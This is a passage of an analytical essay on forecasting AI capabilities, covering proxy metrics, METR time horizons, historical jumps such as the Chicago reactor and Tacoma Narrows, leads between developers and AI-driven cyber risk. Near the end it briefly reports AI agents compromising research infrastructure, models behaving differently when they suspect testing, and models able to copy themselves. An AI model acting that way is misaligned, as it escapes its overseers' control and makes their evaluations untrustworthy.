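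Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also start from expert solutions, but their models only read them. At each token, the researchers record measures such as whether the expert's choice was among the model's top five guesses. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the next step of a good solution.

One study used new measures, taken early in a single training run, to predict how the finished model would score on ten multiple-choice tests after 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computing power. The new measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, but their worst miss was about 7 points, while each of the other methods missed by about 13 at least once.

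| Forecast | How far ahead in computing power | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snell and colleagues: the loss at which an ability appears | up to 4 times, in some cases | up to 0.1 in loss |
| van Adrichem and colleagues: school mathematics | 1,000 times | under 3 points |
| Patel and colleagues: ten multiple-choice tests | 18 times | 2.4 points on average |

Forecasts with errors this small are useful to a developer. But the researchers made their forecasts for models that already existed, on tests that other models had already passed. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores is still one of the few that a frontier developer has published for its own model.

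### Which ability comes at which loss

The writer Gwern Branwen raises the more basic objection that nothing about a particular loss indicates which ability will emerge at that level. Yudkowsky made the same point in his reply to OpenAI's chart of losses. Even Lourie and colleagues, who use loss as a guide to ability in their 2026 paper on small experiments, accept that the abilities themselves may be hard to know in advance.

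This objection applies even if abilities improve smoothly, because an ability that nobody is measuring can still surprise everyone. All the methods above begin with a test and, in most cases, its solutions. Forecasters can use them to predict when a model will pass that test, but not to work out which abilities to test for.

Developers may not know all of a model's abilities even after they have trained it. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that the right prompts could get the game to discuss any subject, which gave them unintended access to the whole of GPT-3.

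Developers also cannot share a single table of losses and abilities. The threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found applies only to their mixture of text and their tokenizer, so it can't be used to interpret OpenAI's losses on its own code. Pachocki could link a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics because OpenAI already had a model at that loss. He predicts that lower losses will bring transformative abilities, but he doesn't name any.

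The objection is weaker for dangers that people can describe beforehand. A developer worried about hacking can write a set of hacking tasks, solve them, and use hints to estimate how far its models are from doing them alone. Van Adrichem and her co-authors recommend trying this for safety tests, though they haven't done so themselves. It would warn developers only of dangers they already expect.

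### Extending trends over time

Forecasters can also ignore loss and extend a trend in the abilities themselves, which already includes the effects of post-training.

Some of these trends are steadier than the failures on single tasks would suggest. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of open-weight models. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models with that much pretraining would not exceed after post-training. They then checked whether these estimates still held for models in the next period, usually three months later.

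On four of six tests, the share of new models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This share measures how many models beat the forecast but not by how much, and three months is a short time. But when the researchers tested another 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026, the old ceilings mostly held. The main exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising.

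METR's time horizon is the best-known trend of this kind. METR times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The metric argument is a reason to think this may be a good scale. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.5% right has an even chance of finishing about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if errors fall at a steady rate, the horizon doubles at regular intervals instead of jumping suddenly.

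In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached around 50 minutes. For the most recent models, the doubling time seemed closer to four months. The table extends both rates by one year and compares them with METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

| | Time horizon, early 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Doubling every seven months | 2.7 hours |
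| Doubling every four months | 6.7 hours |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 14.5 hours (95% interval 6 to 98) |

A forecast from the long-run trend would have been too low by a factor of about five. The faster rate gives an estimate just inside METR's interval, which is wide because the benchmark had few tasks long enough to test such a model. The horizon can also be far longer on benchmark tasks than on real work, as Naam found for OpenAI and Google.

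Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt saw good reasons to expect very fast progress, because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning and trying much larger training runs. That could have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than in 2024, with the horizon doubling in about 135 days instead of 185, but without any very large jumps.

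AI 2027, one of the most prominent fast scenarios, published in April 2025, instead overestimated the speed of progress. Two of its writers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, later graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the forecast speed. That was still faster than the old trend. For general ability and software, assuming that the recent, faster trend would continue gave the best forecasts.

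### Why mathematics outran the forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky, who were on opposite sides of the debate about sudden progress, both thought it unlikely that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. By early 2022, Christiano had put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems, so Yudkowsky's forecast was closer.

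In 2026, AI advanced faster in mathematics than Epoch AI had forecast. In September 2025, Epoch AI had extended existing trends to 2030 and expected AI by then to help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs. Little more than a year later, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in the field.

Mathematics depended less on pretraining than other subjects did. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the near-best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard competition problems over the period they studied, but only from 15% to 52% on a difficult test of general knowledge. A small model can store only a limited number of facts, but post-training can teach it to reason much better, and programs can easily check mathematical answers. Forecasts based on model size or pretraining compute would have missed most of the improvement in mathematics.

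Forecasters also have very little data from which to extrapolate progress on open problems. A partial proof doesn't count as a solution, so the number of famous problems solved stays at zero until a model completes a whole proof. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has a 0.2% chance of completing it, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 13% chance. If a program can check the result and the developer makes ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 2% with the first model and 76% with the second. A count of solved problems would have shown almost no progress before the second model, though measuring accuracy on individual steps could have given some warning.

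## What other fields of engineering show about sudden jumps

Progress has surprised forecasters outside mathematics too. Older technologies have made sudden jumps, and engineers have had decades to work out which ones they could have foreseen. AI Impacts collected examples of these jumps from the history of technology. Microchips, the first nuclear reactor, a hydrogen bomb and a suspension bridge show in more detail what engineers can forecast when they scale something up.

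### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts wanted to know how easy it is to find large discontinuities, and when they tend to happen. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, Facebook and Quora users, people hoping to win a bounty, and image searches for abrupt graphs. They pursued those they could find data for, and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the price of books and deaths from syphilis.

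They calculated how many years of progress each new record represented at the earlier rate, then subtracted the years that had actually passed, so catching up after a pause doesn't count as a jump. If OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026 because the company was recovering from a stall, this method would discount much of the fall.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced robust discontinuities equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. A discontinuity counted as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly departed from it.

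| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
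| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
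| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the researchers' choices. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if their growth was already accelerating along a steeper curve. The steeper curve fits the warships of the time better. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

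### What the ten events had in common

Several of the jumps happened when a technology that had been improving gradually crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liners in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft couldn't fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the transatlantic record as a single jump.

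The first missile to cross the Atlantic is a similar case. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to start faster to go further. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots. Someone following both rockets and aircraft could have predicted that the missile would break the speed record by a huge margin. AI could produce this kind of jump if it improves steadily at a job but customers don't use it for that job until it can finish reliably. To predict the jump, forecasters would have to measure the ability before it is useful.

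Nuclear weapons came from new physics, and the new superconductor came from physics that theory seemed to rule out. Other records came more from someone's willingness to build something strange. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds, and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun was a poor weapon that the Germans used mainly to frighten Parisians.

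*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reduces the causes of sudden jumps to two. Either few people have been working on a problem, so a small group can make several advances in a row, or the technology can't work at all until all its parts are in place. The first hardly fits frontier AI, which already attracts enormous investment. Yudkowsky and Byrnes have the second possibility in mind.

Jumps were also much more common in trends that measured a feature of a product, such as a ship's size. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities of at least ten years, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a discontinuity of more than a century. This suggests that single abilities of AI models are more likely to jump than their overall usefulness. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and errors in image recognition,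 had no discontinuity of even ten years.

Faster progress often followed a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a large jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old rate.

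### Why the base rate is uncertain

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one robust discontinuity, or jump, equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Because AI Impacts was looking for jumps, it treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will have one. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 technologies have jumped, and people nominate 25 of those along with 50 that haven't. A third of the nominated technologies have then jumped, compared with a twentieth of all technologies.

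Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each one and judged that 12 had a big discontinuity. Assuming closer study would confirm a third of these as large and robust, the rate is 4 in 50, or 8%. A member of the AI Impacts project replied that it had investigated eight of the listed technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three, which gives the one-third assumption some support.

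For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to perhaps 30%, but admitted that this was not a principled calculation. The low base rate is a reason to doubt confident predictions of a jump in AI, but evidence about AI itself could still change the estimate a lot.

A sudden jump is much more likely in at least one AI ability than in an overall index of ability. AI Impacts found that large, robust discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years in each trend. At that rate, a single index of AI ability has a 1% chance of one in the next ten years. If 50 abilities each had the same chance, independently of the others, there would be a 39% chance of a jump in at least one. Both figures are rough, because the study favoured trends with jumps but counted only jumps worth more than a century of progress.

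### Microchips

The number of transistors on a chip is probably the most famous smooth trend in engineering. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number would soon settle into doubling about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that every two years gives 77 billion in 2021. Apple's M1 Max, released that year, had 57 billion, so the extrapolation was too high by only about a third.

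The trend lasted partly because the industry planned for it. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps, so companies that made lenses or chemicals knew years ahead what their customers would need. A single company also could not easily get far ahead of the plan, because many kinds of equipment had to improve together.

But a related trend ended in the mid-2000s, when clock speeds stopped rising at a few gigahertz. For decades, engineers had lowered the voltage as they made transistors smaller, so they could fit twice as many on a chip and run them faster without using more power. Then they could no longer lower the voltage much, because the transistors leaked too much current. Twice as many transistors, running faster at the same voltage, would have used about twice as much power in the same area. Transistor counts kept growing, so anyone who had treated them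 as a measure of speed would have been badly wrong.

Pretraining resembles this case fairly closely. Developers order chips and build data centres years ahead because they expect larger models to have lower loss, but ability hasn't reliably tracked loss, much as clock speeds stopped tracking transistor counts. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a trend that continues doesn't show what will happen when it reaches a given level. Someone extrapolating Moore's law could have predicted the chips of 2012, but not that researchers would use them that year to make large neural networks work much better than before.

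### The Chicago reactor

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one, so after n generations there are kⁿ times as many neutrons. The table starts with a million neutrons.

| Generations | Neutrons if k = 0.9994 | Neutrons if k = 1.0006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
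| 1,000 | 549,000 | 1.8 million |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 403 million |

Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in the autumn of 1942 by piling up layers of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the finished pile's multiplication factor as about 1.0006. The team knew where the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction was because it had tracked the neutron activity near the centre and the pile's effective radius throughout construction.

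| Layers | A | R²/A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The activity rises faster and faster, but it is hard to tell from those numbers where it will run away. Fermi plotted R²/A, which in theory falls to zero at the critical size. A straight line through the values at layers 51 and 54 reaches zero at about layer 56. The pile became critical there, and the team stopped at layer 57. A line through the values at layers 29 and 45 reaches zero at layer 52, only four layers too early.

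The forecast before construction was less accurate. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height required by the most cautious estimates. Fermi concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated the multiplication factor by 0.003 or 0.004. That error is less than half a percent, but at least five times the 0.0006 by which the finished pile exceeded the threshold. The team knew from theory what to measure, but couldn't have predicted from theory alone which layer would make the pile critical.

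The team also had time to react because a small share of the neutrons come out seconds late. Without them, the reaction couldn't have sustained itself at 1.0006. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed, the reaction's intensity doubled only about once a minute, and any one strip could stop it. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that going about 0.65% above the threshold would have removed this protection. Fermi's team knew about the danger in advance and stayed well below that level. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody understands AI nearly that well.

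Developers use something like Fermi's method when they forecast a large model's loss from small ones. They have much less evidence for forecasting the software feedback loop. The loop's threshold is r = 1, and Forethought's estimate of r for a fixed supply of chips runs from 0.5 to 2, a much larger uncertainty than Fermi's error.

The reactor is also a misleading comparison because it went through more than a thousand generations of neutrons in a minute, so even a tiny excess over the threshold mattered. In Forethought's model, an r of 1.0006 would make each doubling of software efficiency take only 0.04% less time than the last, too little to notice. A feedback loop in AI research would need to be well past its threshold, or have very short generations, to produce anything as sudden as a runaway reactor.

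### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* states that scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the expected range as 4 to 8 megatons, so the designers had allowed for some uncertainty, but the yield was nearly twice the top of that range.

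The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in a familiar material. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Fast neutrons can split the heavier one, lithium-7, to produce tritium, a powerful fusion fuel, but the designers supposedly treated lithium-7 as almost inert. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat this account in their essay on the Chicago reactor, as an example of the kind of surprise that Fermi was lucky to avoid.

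Bates and Chadwick (2024), who work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call the explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that scientists knew little about the reaction at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the likelihood of one form of the reaction at about a seventh of the modern value. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's. But when Bates and Chadwick simulated the explosion with modern software, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory ran their own software and got similar results.

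Bates and Chadwick suspect other faults in the original calculations, perhaps in the description of materials under extreme pressure, but think the real reason may never be known. Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation because the design is secret. Still, agreement between two laboratories is much better evidence than a story that writers have passed on for decades.

So Castle Bravo is still a good example of a badly wrong forecast, but not of forecasters overlooking one reaction in a known material. It also shows that people can keep accepting a convincing explanation that no one has tested. This is a reason for caution about explanations of surprises in AI, such as the several plausible ones already offered for the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss.

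The United States had already set off a device of about 10 megatons in 1952, so the test's 15 megatons was a modest increase in the record, not a discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts looks for. The test was dangerous because its planners had prepared for a much smaller explosion. An AI developer could likewise be unprepared for a model that stays close to the industry's trend, if it chose its safeguards for a weaker model.

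### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

The George Washington Bridge nearly doubled the record for the longest span when it opened in 1931. Grace notes that it was unusually thin for its length and lacked the usual stiffening trusses, because its engineers relied on a new theory of bridge design. The theory showed that the weight of a long bridge's deck and cables helped keep it steady, so engineers could save money by making the deck less stiff. The bridge was a success, and others followed the same approach.

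The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. Its main span was 2,800 feet, 700 feet shorter than the George Washington Bridge's, so its length was well within engineers' experience. But the bridge was much lighter, and its deck was only 39 feet wide and 8 feet deep. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 miles per hour, the deck began to twist back and forth, and it collapsed about an hour later.

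The designers had treated wind mainly as a steady sideways push, and the bridge could have withstood a much stronger push than it got that day. It collapsed because each twist of the deck changed the airflow in a way that strengthened the next twist. As in the reactor, a small change determines whether the process dies out or grows. If friction in a structure removes slightly more energy than the wind adds, so that each swing is 1% smaller than the last, the motion has almost disappeared after 500 swings. If each swing is instead 1% larger, the motion grows 145-fold over those 500 swings, unless the structure breaks first.

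The engineers Sibly and Walker compared this collapse with earlier bridge disasters in a 1977 study, *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*. They found that in each case engineers had extended a successful type of design until a once-minor effect became the most important one. The bridges were strong enough by the accepted method, but that method left out this effect. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer who wrote several books about failure, argued that long success makes this more likely, because each generation of designers trims the safety margins a little more and forgets why the previous one was careful. Wind had already wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century.

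Sibly and Walker also noticed that the major failures came about 30 years apart, in 1847, 1879, 1907 and 1940. That pattern is much weaker evidence than their account of the mechanism, because it rests on only four cases. They also chose those cases because they were disasters, so the study can't show how often engineers stretch a design without harm.

This case is probably the closest of the four to frontier AI today. After years of success with a familiar kind of network, developers are now extending it in several directions at once, with much more reinforcement learning, longer tasks and large groups of agents. Kaplan's warning that heavy training can magnify a scoring mistake follows the same pattern as Sibly and Walker's explanation. A flaw that hardly matters in a short training run could dominate a long one, and a forecast of loss would not show it.

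The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had moved up and down in light winds since the bridge opened. A professor at the University of Washington had tested models of it and was proposing changes shortly before the collapse. The engineers knew something was wrong but misjudged how much time they had.

### How far the comparisons go

The four products also differed from AI models in what they could do once they existed.

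| Case | What engineers could forecast | What they missed | What the product could do by itself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microchips | Transistor counts, for decades | The end of rising clock speeds | Run the programs people gave it |
| Chicago reactor | The critical layer, from measurements | The exact multiplication factor before construction | Multiply neutrons, but not build another reactor |
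| Castle Bravo | That the bomb would work | Its yield, by a factor of over two | Explode once |
| Tacoma Narrows | Strength against a steady wind | Twisting that fed on itself | Move with the wind |
| Frontier models | Loss and scores on many known tests | Which new abilities will appear | Carry out tasks and, with access to its weights and enough chips, start copies of itself |

Understanding the mechanism helped in every case, but the engineers at Tacoma and Los Alamos had detailed theories that described most of what happened and still left out something that mattered. Fermi's advantage was that he could approach the threshold one layer at a time, with a measurement that showed how close he was and a reliable way to stop. An AI developer can also go step by step, by testing a model during training, but it has no comparable measure for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

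AI agents can interfere with the systems around them, as OpenAI found when some of its agents compromised its research infrastructure. Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which could change how they behave. Fermi's pile couldn't remove its own cadmium strips or behave differently because someone was measuring it, so the methods that made it safe could fail with AI even if developers understood AI equally well. None of the older cases involved this problem.

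Analogies like these can refute general claims. Microchips show that a technology can improve enormously for decades without one company leaping far ahead, and the reactor shows that a sharp threshold can be predictable. Tacoma Narrows shows that a design's long record of success doesn't guarantee that the next version will be safe. But counting such cases can't give the probability of a sudden jump in AI, because writers choose them to illustrate a point, and four other technologies could easily make jumps look more or less common.

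It would be more useful to know how well forecasters would have done at the time. *Description vs simulated prediction*, an essay from the AI Impacts project, distinguishes how often trends jumped from how often people would have been wrong to extend them, and considers whether there would have been hints beforehand. The two rates can differ. An attentive forecaster could have predicted the missile, even though it was a discontinuity of about 500 years, while Castle Bravo surprised its designers even though it hardly changed the record for the largest explosion.

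## Whether one model could threaten the ecosystem that produced it

As with Castle Bravo, a new AI model could do great harm without being far ahead of the trend. For one model to threaten the ecosystem it came from, three things have to be true:

- The model has a large enough margin over whatever would have to stop it, such as rival models or the people who defend computer systems.
- Its abilities include one that does damage where defences change slowly.
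- Somebody uses that ability to cause harm, or the model does so itself.

A model can reach a dangerous ability without a sudden leap, though a leap would take it further past the threshold. Suppose every door in a country has the same lock, which takes a skill of 100 to pick, and the best model's skill rises by three points with each release. The release that takes it from 98 to 101 is an ordinary improvement, but it lets the model open every door, and the country may need years to replace the locks.

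Software updates already have this weakness. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that a model anyone can download could exploit the delay between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. That model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six or seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

How large a lead has to be depends on the threat. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a mid-2026 essay from Second Thoughts, puts Chinese developers about eight months behind the leaders and considers that gap enough to make a product uncompetitive. A developer would need a far larger lead to overpower everyone else. An attacker exploiting a security flaw only has to be faster than the people repairing it.

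### The lead between developers

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. Ivanov reports Epoch AI's trend for the frontier as 16.6 points a year, so the five-point lead is about 3.6 months of progress. Noise is unlikely to explain the whole lead, since Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which was only about three points behind it.

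By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra on a different scale, and second only to Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was about two points further back. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Fable 5.2 in robotics but worse in factual knowledge and on a test of physics reasoning. A model's overall lead is therefore a poor guide to whether it leads in any one dangerous ability.

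The lead has changed several times. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead when its progress sped up in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after a similar change in late 2025. In mid-2026, the Second Thoughts essay described the race between them as "too close to call". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's best score stayed at about 157 from February to early September, then reached 166 in October. A developer can evidently go half a year without improving its best score and then close most of the gap with the leaders.

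This supports Hanson's case against large leads, though only for a very small group of companies. The Second Thoughts essay says that five companies could spend the billions of dollars a cutting-edge model takes, and that three of them (Meta, xAI and Google) were getting little success for their money.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching. The developer can't recall it. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore the time defenders have before an ability becomes available to everyone.

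The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results for short security tasks and for simulated attacks on whole networks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index made up of cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI compared general ability, and so did Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

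| Source | Ability | Period | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days for the model Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The shorter figures may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

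In July AISI warned that its estimate couldn't show whether open-weight models would match the large gains that closed models had made in the spring. By December open-weight models had mostly matched those gains. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model whose weights became available in November with one that Anthropic released in June. The two performed about equally on three new simulated networks, and neither completed AISI's hardest one. Open-weight models were still about five months behind, but everyone now had access to much stronger abilities.

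### What the companies keep to themselves

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The report draws on more than two dozen sources but does not quantify the gap.

The loss figures that the companies published around the same time give a rough estimate of how much pretraining contributes to the gap in ability. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss about 0.03 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, which is about two months of progress at OpenAI's fast 2026 rate, or about nine months at its average rate since GPT-4. For Anthropic, the difference between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased November model is three to five months of progress. Post-training could make the true gap in ability larger or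 smaller.

Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. This would keep the models away from criminals but also leave outside defenders to prepare with weaker ones. If a company held back every model for a year and then released only the newest, the public could see a jump of 16.6 points even though progress inside the company had been smooth. A thief who copied the weights would have the stronger model immediately. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

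### How faster progress widens a lead

The same lead in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. The table converts leads into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, first at the trend of 16.6 points a year and then at twice that rate, roughly the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic.

| Lead | At 16.6 points a year | At 33.2 points a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.4 | 2.8 |
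| 3 months | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 6 months | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 12 months | 16.6 | 33.2 |

If the best available model gained 33 points a year instead of 17, a three-month lead would be worth about eight points instead of about four. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Defenders who need a year to complete a repair would also face a model that had improved by 33 points in that time, rather than 17.

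The lead, measured in months, would also grow if only the leader sped up. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and then progresses twice as fast as its rival. After a year, it leads by about 21 points, which would take the rival 15 months to cover at its own pace. A software feedback loop inside one company could produce this. In mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers could already use Mythos, its best model, for their own research, while rivals had to work with weaker tools.

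The lead would keep growing only if the rival continued to lack the same kind of help. That seems unlikely at present, because OpenAI has also automated much of its research, and useful methods rarely stay secret for long. But if both companies keep their strongest models internal, they could pull further ahead of everyone else even while staying level with each other.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. AISI counts its performance and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and Mythos Preview scored 165 a month later. The best score by October was 171, so the index rose more in that one month than in the next six. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

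Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos only for cybersecurity work, according to the Second Thoughts essay. This kept harmful use down while defenders looked for flaws in their own systems. But restricting one model gave limited protection, because GPT-5.5 came out the same month and scored only three points lower.

Governments responded with warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports.

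OpenAI followed a similar policy with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company judged the model to have reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and at first limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers. But OpenAI planned general access much sooner, giving the model to a limited set of organisations first and opening it to paying users within days. That leaves anyone outside the group of trusted testers barely enough time to install an update, and too little to redesign a system.

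A wave of disclosures of serious software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took it as the moment AI's cyber risks started to materialise. Lambert's best guess was that work to repair the internet had sped up out of public view, and that reports of overstretched emergency teams were a sign that the system was working.

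Finding a software flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Suppose AI helps a group of programmers find 200 serious flaws a month, but they can fix only 150. After a year they have a backlog of 600, or four months of work, and it is still growing. AI can help write the fixes too, but people may still have to test them and persuade users to install them.

So far there is little sign of a general collapse. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites Epoch AI data showing that cyber incidents had stayed flat since Fable 5's release in June. Those data predate Black October, and attackers may keep a successful break-in secret for months. Still, a very large gain in offensive ability did not immediately lead to a matching rise in known harm.

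### The weaknesses in cryptography

Mythos Preview's results were also an early warning about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two improved attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other applied to a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

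The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), considered the timing good because the world was already moving from older public-key algorithms to post-quantum ones, and a powerful new way of testing the replacements could build confidence in them. But his post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out a bottleneck in checking results. Anyone can check a complete attack by running the code, but for subtler results experts often have to confirm that a machine-checked proof proves the right theorem.

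On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about a more serious discovery. Each company had been testing unreleased models when its researchers discovered, independently of the other's, that some of the cryptography used online is weaker than people had thought. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, but they don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

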